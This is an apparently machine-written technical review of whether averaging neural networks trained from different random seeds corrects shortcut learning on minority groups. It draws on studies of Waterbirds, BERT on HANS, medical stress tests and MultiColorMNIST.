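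The seed can still matter if the network is so narrow that one of the peaks ends up with no units. For data in four clusters, where opposite clusters share a label, there are four peaks, and the probability that $m$ units miss at least one of them is at most about $4(3/4)^m$ when the clusters are tight. This bound is about 1.3% for 20 units and two in a million for 50. In an experiment with 4,096 units, almost all ended up pointing in one of the four predicted directions.

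An ensemble depends on whether its members make the same predictions, and comparing their weights does not settle that, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for example, changes the weight matrices but not the outputs. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found that, in several kinds of deep network, networks trained from different initializations did not share the most important directions in their weight matrices. But Yunis notes that when other researchers reordered one network's units to match another's, the important directions matched as well.

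### Memorizing the minority

A network that relies on a shortcut should make errors on the training examples where the shortcut fails, and training penalizes those errors. Large networks can avoid these errors by memorizing the examples. In their study of network width, Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks made no training errors on the minority groups but performed worst on new images from those groups.

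Separately trained networks may learn the same shortcut because it requires them to memorize fewer training images. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorize the 240 minority images, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize every image in which the bird is too unclear to classify. If there are more than 240 of these unclear images, relying on the background requires less memorization.

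Sagawa and colleagues make this precise in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The noise is different for every example, so the model can use it to correct its output on one training example with almost no effect on any other. Memorizing more examples this way requires larger weights. If the model relies on the spurious feature, the squared size of the weights needs to grow only with the number of minority examples, whereas if it relies on a noisier core feature, it grows with the size of the whole training set.

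Gradient descent on this model tends toward the smallest-weight solution that fits all the training data. When the minority is small enough, that solution favors the shortcut, and in one such setting its worst-group error is provably at least two thirds. The solution depends only on the training data, so every seed approaches the same one.

Deep networks trained from different seeds may memorize the minority examples in different ways, but this would do little to improve an ensemble, because memorizing those examples does not help any of its members classify new images.

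Giving the minority extra weight did not solve the problem for large networks, because the weights have little effect once a network fits every example. Discarding majority images until all the groups were the same size worked better. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% with the extra weight. The composition of the training set, which all members of a seed ensemble share, thus had a large effect on what the network learned.

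### When the shortcut wins

Simplicity is only one of the things that determine which feature a network learns. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a linear model with a core feature of strength $\beta_c$ and a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$ that agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of the examples. The shortcut dominates when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

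If both weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to how fast each weight grows in the first step. The factor $2\alpha-1$ appears because examples where the shortcut fails push the shortcut's weight in the opposite direction. With $\alpha=0.95$, as on Waterbirds, the background's weight would grow faster than the bird's in that step if the background were more than about 1.11 times as strong as the bird.

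The amount of data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A predictor costs $L$ bits to describe, and each of the $N$ training examples costs another $D$ bits for what the predictor gets wrong. If the shortcut is cheaper to describe but less accurate than the core feature, the two total costs are equal at

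$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{core}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{core}}}.$$

The theory predicts that a network will use the shortcut below $N^*$ and the core feature above it. To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, with the digit's color as a shortcut. As they increased the number of training images, the networks gradually shifted from using color to using shape. In a second series, networks given enough data switched from using the digit's shape to using complicated watermarks that predicted the label better in training. Across both series, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

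More data can therefore move a network away from a simple shortcut, though it may also lead the network to a more complicated one. Adding ensemble members does not have this effect, because each member still trains on the same number of examples, $N$.

The choice of optimizer can also affect which features a network learns, although Shah and colleagues saw no effect from switching between three common ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a pixel to images of digits as a shortcut and compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimizer. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the stronger feature. With a bright pixel, Muon did better because it learned both features at once, while SGD mainly learned the pixel. The members of a seed ensemble all use the same optimizer, so they share any bias it creates toward particular features.

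### From artificial data to photographs

Networks trained on photographs rarely ignore the core feature completely. A network that used only the background would get almost every waterbird on land wrong, but the network in the table at the start got 72.6% of them right, so it must have made some use of the bird. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that the role of simplicity bias differs between types of image task.

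One likely reason is pretraining. Networks for Waterbirds usually start from weights trained on a large, varied set of photographs, so they already respond to the shapes and textures of animals. The bird may then be almost as easy to use as the background. Shah and colleagues saw a similar effect in their artificial data. When they started training from a network that already relied on slabs, it kept part of that reliance and added the linear feature.

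A network can also encode a feature that its predictions hardly use. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a network from scratch on images that stacked a digit with a photograph, always pairing each digit with the same one of ten photograph classes. They then paired digits and photographs at random and fitted a simple classifier to the activations in the network's last layer. The classifier identified the digit with about 99% accuracy and the photograph's class with at most about 45%. Guessing would give 10%, and the same kind of network reaches roughly 90% when trained on the photographs alone. The activations therefore held some, but not all, of the information needed to identify the photograph's class. Methods that retrain only a network's last layer depend on such information being there.

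If the members of an ensemble use both the bird and the background, they might combine the two differently and misclassify different birds. But they might also give the background about the same weight, and then they would all fail on the birds that are hardest to recognize.

Morwani and colleagues provide some evidence for the second possibility. They froze a pretrained network and trained small classifiers with one hidden layer on its 2,048 output features. On Waterbirds, three directions among those features almost entirely determined a classifier's predictions. Replacing everything else with values from another image lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%. These three directions may well contain information about both the bird and the background.

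Two classifiers trained independently in this way made nearly the same errors. On average, the one with fewer errors shared 97.1% of them with the other. If both have an error rate of 8.1%, they disagree on about 0.5% of images, or about 27 of the 5,794 in the standard test set. Even if all 27 were waterbirds on land, they would make up about 4% of that group, so a majority vote among such classifiers could not move the group's accuracy more than about four points from the classifiers' mean.

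However, all of these classifiers used the same frozen network, and only the small part on top was trained separately. Networks trained separately throughout could differ more in how much they rely on the background.

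## When networks from different seeds differ in their reliance on a shortcut

Separately trained networks can rely on a shortcut to different extents, and averaging can correct more errors when they do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons a network that does well on ordinary test data can fail elsewhere. In a structural failure, using the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution, so training leads every network to use it. In an underspecified failure, several solutions are about equally accurate on the training distribution, and arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one a network learns. Networks from the same pipeline should therefore share structural failures and differ in underspecified ones.

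### What makes a failure structural

D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgment, which may rest on information that the photograph lacks, so the most accurate classifier for such photographs has to use them. The marks will be missing in a clinic where the network is supposed to help make the diagnosis, and retraining it with another seed would not stop it from relying on them.

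Waterbirds has a structural component too, and the group sizes show how strong it is. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. If the choice of background did not depend on what the individual bird looked like, Bayes' rule implies that the most accurate classifier for such data labels a bird on land "waterbird" only when

$$\frac{P(\text{appearance}\mid\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{appearance}\mid\text{landbird})}>\frac{3498}{56}\approx 62.$$

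On a water background, the threshold is $184/1057\approx0.17$. A bird whose appearance is 20 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds is thus labeled "waterbird" on water and "landbird" on land. Networks that came close to the best possible accuracy would all mislabel the same ambiguous waterbirds on land, and so would their average.

D'Amour and colleagues give a purely underspecified theoretical example, using networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two such networks have the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, roughly triples that network's squared error and hardly affects the other's. Averaging works well against this kind of failure because a shift that changes only one member's output changes the mean of $M$ members by only $1/M$ as much.

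To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues ran the same pipeline many times with different seeds and checked that the networks did almost equally well on ordinary test data. They then gave the networks stress tests, which probe a particular weakness, such as dependence on one type of camera. If scores vary much more across seeds on the stress test than on ordinary data, poor performance on the stress test is at least partly due to underspecification. If all the networks do equally badly, the problem is probably structural.

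Simple shortcuts can produce failures that look structural. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained classifiers on several datasets with a planted shortcut, such as the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces. When the shortcut was that simple, the classifiers relied on it almost exclusively. Many had memorized the minority images in the training set, but their accuracy on new minority images fell steeply.

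### Stress tests in medicine

In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks, differing only in their seed, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' scores varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set or with most of the familiar cameras. Small samples give noisier scores, and there were only 287 photographs from the new camera type, against 3,712 in the ordinary test set. But the difference in spread remained significant after the researchers allowed for sample size (one-sided $p=0.007$).

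They also fine-tuned ten networks to classify skin conditions and measured accuracy separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which comes close to measuring how much group accuracy varies between seeds. On some skin types, accuracy varied more between the networks than it did overall. To test whether small group sizes alone could explain this, they shuffled the skin types among the images at random and measured the spread again. For type IV, with 798 images, accuracy rarely varied as much on the random groups as on the real one ($p=0.03$). For types II, III and V, chance could explain the spread. One such result among four comparisons is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

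Their third medical pipeline predicts from hospital records whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors order blood tests at particular times of day and order more for patients they are worried about, so the pattern of tests predicts the injury even though it isn't part of the patient's physiology. The researchers altered test patients' records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests not needed for the diagnosis. They then compared two networks that differed only in their seed. When they moved early-morning records to the night, 1,700 of one network's warnings disappeared and 1,663 of the other's, but only 646 of these were the same warnings, though some of the rest may be warnings the other network never gave. Much of the damage was therefore specific to one seed, so averaging the networks could correct some of it.

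D'Amour and colleagues also trained a network without the time of day, and it did as well as the others on ordinary test data. This suggests that the networks did not need the time of day, as one would expect if the failure was underspecified. If the failure had been structural, removing the time of day would have lowered the network's accuracy. However, the network could still predict the time of day from the other data with 85% accuracy, so the experiment did not remove the shortcut completely.

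### A shortcut that every network uses to some extent

A failure can be partly structural and partly underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. They used each network to compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for many other professions. A network that did not associate professions with gender would give the two comparisons equal scores on average. They calculated how closely the difference between the scores followed the share of women in each profession in the United States.

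That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 networks, although all of them judged similarity about equally well. The networks with the weakest correlation were hardly worse at the task, so it did not require a strong one. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the correlation.

None of the 100 networks had a correlation near zero. The slope of the score difference plotted against the share of women measures how much a network relies on gender, and an averaged ensemble's slope is exactly the mean of its members' slopes. When all the slopes have the same sign, averaging protects against ending up with an unusually biased network but cannot remove the association.

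### One hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much networks from different seeds can differ on examples where a shortcut fails. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the output layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test pairs, every network's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs on average.

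When the second sentence of a training pair reuses the words of the first, the first usually implies it, so a network can do well by checking for shared words. McCoy and colleagues tested this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which such shortcuts often give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table covers the five types of pair in which the second sentence rearranges words from the first but does not follow from it. Random guessing would score 50%.

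| Type of sentence pair | Lowest of 100 networks | Highest | Mean | Expected vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 33% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 41% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

McCoy and colleagues did not build ensembles. The last column gives the calculated average accuracy of a majority vote of five randomly chosen networks, assuming all pairs of one type are equally hard. Under this assumption, the vote would be less accurate than a single network on every type, because every mean is below 50%. If some pairs are much easier than others, voting could help, but it could at most double the mean, to 38% on swapped sentences and 2% on passives.

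One pipeline can produce both kinds of failure. Nearly all the networks got nearly all the passives wrong, as in a structural failure, but on the other four sentence types the best network scored at least 58 points higher than the worst. On swapped sentences, the mean of 19% and standard deviation of 17 points imply that fewer than a quarter of the networks got at least half right, so the network that scored 66% was unusual.

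Averaging can help only if networks from different seeds vary, but variation is not enough, because most of the networks may still be wrong about a given example. Suppose that a fifth of networks ignore a shortcut and classify the whole minority group correctly, while the rest follow it and get the whole group wrong. Single networks then have a mean accuracy of 20% on the group. An ensemble of five classifies the group correctly only if at least three of its members ignore the shortcut, which happens 5.8% of the time. If instead four fifths of networks ignore the shortcut, the ensemble succeeds 94.2% of the time, compared with 80% for a single network. The networks vary equally in both cases, but averaging favors whichever kind is more common.

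The 100 BERTs do seem to be of two kinds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the networks by basin, a region of weights where the loss is low. This gave essentially the same division as sorting them by their scores on the rearranged sentences, with the networks that generalize in one basin and those that rely on shared words in another. Training more seeds would add networks from both basins without changing the proportion.

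### Averaging all the networks or choosing one

D'Amour and colleagues were skeptical of ensembles as a remedy because some equally accurate networks do badly in new settings, so averaging them all might not work better there than carefully choosing one. They averaged up to 50 image classifiers with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet from different seeds. Larger ensembles were more accurate on ordinary images, which also improved their results on the stress tests. But the more the networks' accuracy varied on a stress test, the more of them it took to beat the best single network. On heavily pixelated images, even the average of all 50 did not beat it.

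The 50 networks had a mean accuracy of 19.7% on the pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the accuracies were roughly normally distributed, the best network would have reached about 25%, so an ensemble could have beaten a typical member by almost five points and still been less accurate than the best one. Finding the best network also requires labelled examples of the kind on which the others fail. D'Amour and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches when such examples are available, by averaging only the networks that pass a test on them.

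### How much group accuracy varies between seeds

On Waterbirds, the spread between runs depends on whether the training set contains any minority images. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports that worst-group accuracy under standard training varied by ±1.5 points on the usual version and ±6.9 points on the version without minority images. Average accuracy varied less, by ±1.0 and ±3.0 points. The seed may matter more without minority images because a network can then classify the training images correctly by the bird, the background or any mixture of the two.

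Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated which part of the seed causes such variation. They trained small networks on US census data to predict income and measured the difference in error rates between women and men. This difference varied much more between runs than the networks' overall score did. They then trained 50 networks with different initial weights but the same order of training examples, and another 50 with the same initial weights but different orders. Changing only the order produced as much variation as changing both, while changing only the initial weights produced very little.

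The gap between women and men even shifted considerably between passes through the data in a single run. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the most recent training examples, which especially affect predictions for under-represented groups. This variation is more like noise than a lasting choice between features, so averaging might remove it more easily. How an ensemble's members differ also matters. In this setting, networks with different initial weights would still have had about the same gap if they had seen the data in the same order.

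Large variance between seeds makes it hard to show that an ensemble helps a group. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. Two single runs therefore have to differ by about $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma\approx2.77\,\sigma$ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies this rule to speech recognition models, using six seeds. One measure of the gap between accents varied so much between seeds that reliably detecting a moderate difference would take about 94 runs per model. With only six seeds to estimate $\sigma$, such figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

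If the spreads for Waterbirds are standard deviations, the same rule gives a threshold of about 4 points of worst-group accuracy on the usual version and 19 on the harsher one. A study that compared one ensemble with one network could easily miss a real gain or report one that doesn't exist.

Ensembles vary less between repetitions than single networks do. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collects figures from earlier work in medical imaging. The standard deviation of the score between repetitions was 0.024 for single networks and 0.005 for ensembles in classifying lymph nodes, and 0.022 and 0.012 in detecting pancreatic cancer. These are overall scores, and Sanchez and colleagues expect that variation within subgroups may remain substantial even on large test sets. A smaller spread also does not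 imply a better result. In the example where a fifth of the seeds ignore the shortcut, large ensembles would be highly consistent because nearly all of them would get the whole group wrong.

### Digits on backgrounds that give away the label

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) tested seed ensembles while varying how hard the shortcut was to learn. Each image shows a handwritten digit as a black silhouette on a small color photograph. Each of the ten digits has its own set of $N$ photographs, with none shared between digits. A network can therefore classify every training image by recognizing either the digit or the photograph.

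To use the shortcut, a network needs to memorize only ten photographs when $N=1$ and 640 when $N=64$. The digits are equally easy at every $N$, and the same kind of network reached about 94% accuracy when trained on them without backgrounds.

Hidayat tested the networks on two kinds of shifted data. The shuffled test places each digit on a training photograph that belongs to a different digit, so the background points to a particular wrong answer. The unseen-background test uses new photographs, which give no useful information about the label but could cause errors because they are unfamiliar.

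For the shuffled test, Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, the share of images for which the prediction is the digit that the photograph belonged to in training. With $\hat y(x)$ as the predicted digit and $y_{\text{bg}}(x)$ as the background's digit, it is

$$\text{BFR}=P\big(\hat y(x)=y_{\text{bg}}(x)\big).$$

The main experiments used LeNet, a small image classifier with about 62,000 parameters, trained to minimize the squared error between its outputs and the correct labels. For each $N$, Hidayat generated five datasets and trained four ensembles of eight networks on each. The table compares single networks with the full ensembles. The thesis reports the cross-entropy (log loss) results as differences from the squared-error results, and the accuracies in the last row were calculated from those differences.

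| Test | Loss | $N$ | One network | Eight networks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Squared error | 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% | +4.6 |
| Shuffled | Squared error | 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% | +17.1 |
| Unseen backgrounds | Squared error | 4 | 45.7% | 67.6% | +21.9 |
| Shuffled | Cross-entropy | 8 | 38.2% | 37.3% | −0.9 |

In the shuffled test, ensembles helped most when the shortcut was of intermediate difficulty. When each digit had only one or two photographs, the networks followed the background almost every time, and so did their average. With $N=8$, averaging raised accuracy by 17.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). At $N=32$ and above, single networks were already more than 91% accurate, and averaging barely changed that. The choice of networks in the ensemble also affected results most at intermediate $N$, which suggests that the seeds differed most there.

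Most of the gain at $N=8$ came from adding the second network. Two networks cannot outvote each other, so when one followed the digit and the other the background, the average probably favored the more confident network. That must usually have been the one that followed the digit.

The background-follow rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight ($N=8$). The networks train independently, so the fall must come from averaging, not from a change in the networks themselves. The ensemble's accuracy and follow rate add up to 104.7%, so the shuffle must have left some digits on photographs of their own class, where a correct prediction counts toward both. Even a network that ignored the background would therefore have a follow rate above zero, and the part of the rate that reflects real reliance on the background fell by a larger proportion than the two percentages suggest.

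At $N=4$, averaging helped much more with unseen backgrounds than with shuffled ones, probably because networks that rely on the background make different mistakes when the photograph is new. None of them has learned a label for it, so their errors are spread over the other nine digits and partly cancel. In the shuffled test, all such networks have learned the same wrong label for a photograph, so their errors reinforce one another. Minority groups in Waterbirds are more like the shuffled test, because forests and lakes appeared in training, where each was associated with the label that is wrong for these groups.

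### Loss, network size and other limits

The gain from averaging depended heavily on the loss function. With cross-entropy, the largest gain in the shuffled test was 5.3 points, at $N=16$, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.9. At $N=8$, where averaging had helped most with squared error, averaging networks trained with cross-entropy made no appreciable difference, and single networks were 33 points less accurate than with squared error. The thesis lists only one set of training settings, including an unusually high learning rate, and part of the difference could arise because these settings suit squared error better. Still, cross-entropy is more common for classifiers, so the smaller gain may be more typical.

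Hidayat also compared a pair of WRN-16-1 networks, with about 349,000 parameters together, to a single larger WRN-28-1 network, with 369,000. At $N=16$ in the shuffled test, the larger network was 25.4 points more accurate than the pair, with a wide confidence interval of 7.4 to 42.5. This fits the argument by Abe and colleagues that a larger network can replace an ensemble. But larger networks were not consistently more accurate. At $N=8$, a single LeNet, the smallest network, reached 71.3% accuracy, compared with 13.0% for WRN-16-1 and 26.6% for WRN-28-1. Hidayat's explanation is that larger networks can memorize more photographs and therefore keep using the shortcut at higher $N$.

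Hidayat acknowledges that excluding some of the larger networks, which did not learn even the ordinary task, weakens the comparison. At $N=16$, this removed 6 of 20 results for WRN-16-1 and 1 of 10 for WRN-28-1. The ensembles of this type also had only two members, and their largest gain over a single network, 2.5 points, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Hidayat's other caveats concern how far the results carry over. The images are artificial, and the thesis includes no test on Waterbirds or a similar benchmark. The background predicts the digit perfectly in training, whereas most real shortcuts sometimes fail, leaving some minority examples to learn from. The follow rate also misses cases in which the background misleads a network into some other wrong answer. The thesis measures mean accuracy over the shuffled images, nearly all of which have a misleading background. This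 approximates accuracy on minority examples as a whole, but accuracy on the worst combination of digit and background could be much lower.

### Agreement as a substitute for labels

If networks from different seeds tended to disagree wherever a shortcut misled them, users could detect the failure without labelled data. Several methods estimate networks' accuracy on new data from how often they agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these and nine other methods of predicting accuracy on unlabelled data. It scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across a set of trained networks, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

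On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, the agreement method reached a correlation of 0.99. Yu and colleagues also tested it on three datasets with strong spurious correlations, using only the worst group in each as test data. The correlation was 0.47 for waterbirds on land, 0.16 for blond men in CelebA, and −0.53 for women with an illness in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The negative value means that the method tended to rank less accurate networks higher. Each test used 30 networks that differed in architecture, pretraining and seed.

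High agreement can mean that the networks are all correct or all wrong. Methods based on confidence have a similar problem. Yu and colleagues note that networks with standard training tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence.

To check whether spurious correlations were responsible, they also tested the methods on single categories of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These categories are also subgroups but have no strong spurious correlation, and the agreement method achieved correlations between 0.68 and 0.92 on them. The check is indirect because it uses different images. The agreement method also failed on tissue samples from a new hospital, with a correlation of −0.64, although the benchmark does not class that dataset as having a subgroup shift.

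## When the data contain several shortcuts

Averaging the members' predictions could correct errors on minority groups even if every member relied on shortcuts, as long as they relied on different ones. This idea builds on a theory of why ensembling networks trained from different seeds improves accuracy on ordinary test data.

### How an ensemble collects features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) observe in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that an image often contains more evidence than a classifier needs. A classifier can recognize a car by its wheels, headlights or windows. Most photographs of cars show all three, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

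Their simplest example has two classes and four features. Features $v_1$ and $v_2$ indicate class 1, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ indicate class 2. In 80% of images, both features of the correct class appear at full strength. Another 10% show only the first, and the last 10% show only the second. Every image also contains one feature of the wrong class at a tenth of full strength. For example, a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes.

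A network first learns one feature of each class, for example $v_1$ and $v_3$. These are enough to classify 90% of the training images, namely all those with both features and half of the rest. Once the network classifies these images confidently, they have almost no further effect on its weights. The remaining 10% are too few for it to learn the other two features, so it memorizes the noise in those images instead. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new images.

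A network is equally likely to learn either feature of each pair, depending on its random initial weights. If the choices for the two classes are independent, five networks together cover all four features with probability $(15/16)^2\approx88\%$, and ten networks with probability 99.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer networks and many classes. If a share $\mu$ of the images show only one feature of their class clearly, a single network has a test error of about $\mu/2$, while a fairly small ensemble has a test error of at most $0.001\mu$.

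In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, ten networks of a standard type had a mean accuracy of 71.7%, and their ensemble reached 76.9%. Training the ten together as one large model gave 68.9%, so the ensemble's size does not explain its advantage. A single network trained to imitate the ensemble's outputs reached 73.7%, which suggests that one network can learn more features than it does from the labels alone. Averaging did not help on artificial data without several features per class. Shah and colleagues' ensembles of networks trained on equally simple features fit the same explanation.

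### Missing features and misleading ones

In this theory, averaging can correct the errors on a whole group. A network that has learned $v_1$ but not $v_2$ fails on the images of class 1 that show only $v_2$. Allen-Zhu and Li average raw scores, which a network normally converts into probabilities. If one of five members has learned $v_2$, it gives the correct class a score of 1, while the five scores for the wrong class sum to at most 0.5. The average therefore favors the correct class. A majority vote would not improve expected accuracy on these images, because half of all seeds fail on any one of them.

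However, all the features in this theory are valid, and the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In an image of a waterbird in a forest, the background shortcut is present at full strength and points to the wrong label. Suppose some members have learned only the bird and the others only the background, and each gives its chosen label a score of 1. The average is then correct only if more than half of the members have learned the bird.

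The theory also assumes that the two features of a class are comparable in strength. One may be consistently somewhat stronger, and the initial weights can still reverse the order in which a network learns them. If only 5% of networks learned the weaker feature, an ensemble of five would have just a 23% chance of containing at least one of them.

### Shortcuts that fail independently

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply the idea to shortcuts. Their model has three classes, several core features and several spurious ones, and in training every feature predicts the label perfectly. The core features continue to do so in new settings, but each spurious feature's link to a class breaks with probability $p$. If the true class is $y$, spurious feature $j$ points to the class

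$$c_j=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } 1-p,\\ \text{one of the three classes at random} & \text{with probability } p.\end{cases}$$

Each spurious feature can stop matching its class independently of the others, and when it does, the whole class is affected. For example, all the dogs in a new setting might be on grass, when only cows were on grass in the training data. Lin and colleagues measure accuracy averaged over all such settings. They assume but do not prove that separately trained networks learn different subsets of the features, and cite Allen-Zhu and Li in support.

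In their main example, each of two networks uses two core features and three spurious ones, and the networks share no features. A network scores each class by the number of features that indicate it. For a dog, both core features always indicate "dog". The network is wrong if all three spurious features indicate "cow", because "cow" then wins three to two. If two indicate "cow" and one indicates "camel", "dog" and "cow" tie, and the network is wrong half the time. Across both wrong classes, the network's error is $5p^3/27$.

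Averaging the two networks gives "dog" four points from core features, so a wrong class needs almost all six shortcuts to win. The error falls to

$$\frac{2p^5}{81}+\frac{17p^6}{729}.$$

At $p=0.9$, accuracy rises from 86.5% for one network to 97.3% for the average. Lin and colleagues' simulations gave 86.6% and 97.4%. (Their proposition states the single network's error as $p^3/9$, which would mean an accuracy of 91.9% and does not match the simulation.)

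They also derive an approximate result for any number of features. Let each network use $n_v$ core and $n_s$ spurious features, and let $\rho$ be the share of its spurious features that the other network uses too. Their formulas then simplify to

$$\text{one network: } F_p(t),\qquad \text{average of two: } F_p\!\left(t\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\right),\qquad t=\frac{(1-p)\,n_s+n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function. Without overlap, averaging multiplies $t$ by 1.41. With half of the shortcuts in common it multiplies $t$ by 1.15, and with all of them in common it has no effect. The overlap $\rho$ plays the same part here as the correlation $r$ between members' errors did in the formula for squared error. The gain does not require either network to rely less on shortcuts.

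### When two wrong answers average to a right one

Averaging can give the correct label even for an image that both networks misclassify. Lin and colleagues imagine training data in which dogs have black fur and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses shape and fur. The test image shows a dog with brown fur on grass.

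| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Cow |
| Network using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Camel |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Dog |

Both networks detect partial evidence for "dog", but each gives its highest score to a different wrong answer, so averaging halves the score of each wrong answer. This works only if neither network's scores are much larger than the other's. If one network's raw scores were more than twice as large as in the table, its wrong answer would still have the highest score after averaging.

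On Waterbirds and CelebA, an ensemble cannot correct an image that all its members misclassify. Both datasets have only two classes, so the members all choose the same wrong one. Each member's margin on the image is negative, whether measured in raw scores or in probabilities, so the average margin is also negative.

Averaging networks that use different shortcuts can still help in a two-class task, when one member is right by a wider margin than the other is wrong. Repeating the count above for two classes at $p=0.9$, with two core and three spurious features per network, gives an error of 9.1% for one network and 3.9% for the average of two. But in each case that averaging corrects, at least one member was already right.

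### Thirty-two colored patches

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a dataset of images, each with a handwritten digit and 32 colored patches. In training, every patch has a fixed color for each digit, so any patch alone identifies the digit. At test time, each patch independently takes a color chosen at random from ten with probability $p$. A control dataset, SingleColorMNIST, gives all 32 patches in an image the same color, so it has only one shortcut.

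They trained small networks with one hidden layer of 64 units from different random initial weights and averaged their outputs. The table gives the accuracy on the test images.

| Networks averaged | 32 shortcuts, $p=0.7$ | 32 shortcuts, $p=0.8$ | 32 shortcuts, $p=0.9$ | One shortcut, $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 49.3% | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 56.0% | 29.9% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 62.0% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
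| 8 | 85.6% | 63.5% | 33.7% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.9% | 34.5% | 27.8% |

With 32 shortcuts and $p=0.8$, an ensemble of sixteen networks was more than 15 points more accurate than a single network. Lin and colleagues also blackened individual patches and measured how much the predictions changed. The two networks depended on different subsets of the patches, and their ensemble depended on more patches than either network alone.

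With one shortcut, averaging made no difference. A classifier that used only the color would be right on the 20% of images where the link holds and on a tenth of the others, or 28% in all. The networks' accuracy was almost exactly that, so they apparently didn't use the digit's shape. In the version with 32 shortcuts, the ensemble's gain may also have little to do with the digit's shape. Combining more patches makes it more likely that more patches indicate the correct digit than any other, even if no network can recognize its shape.

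### Whether seeds choose different shortcuts

The patches in MultiColorMNIST are all of the same kind, so no patch has an obvious advantage. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared shortcuts of different kinds. They trained networks on images of simple objects in which color, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, and tested them on images in which these cues conflicted.

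Networks of three very different architectures followed color nearly 100% of the time. Two of them used none of the other cues, and the third used them only a little. The ranking of the cues hardly changed over ten random initializations, so an ensemble of networks trained from different seeds would also have followed color. When the researchers removed color as a cue, the networks relied mainly on size. On photographs of faces, no cue dominated so completely, but the networks generally relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age.

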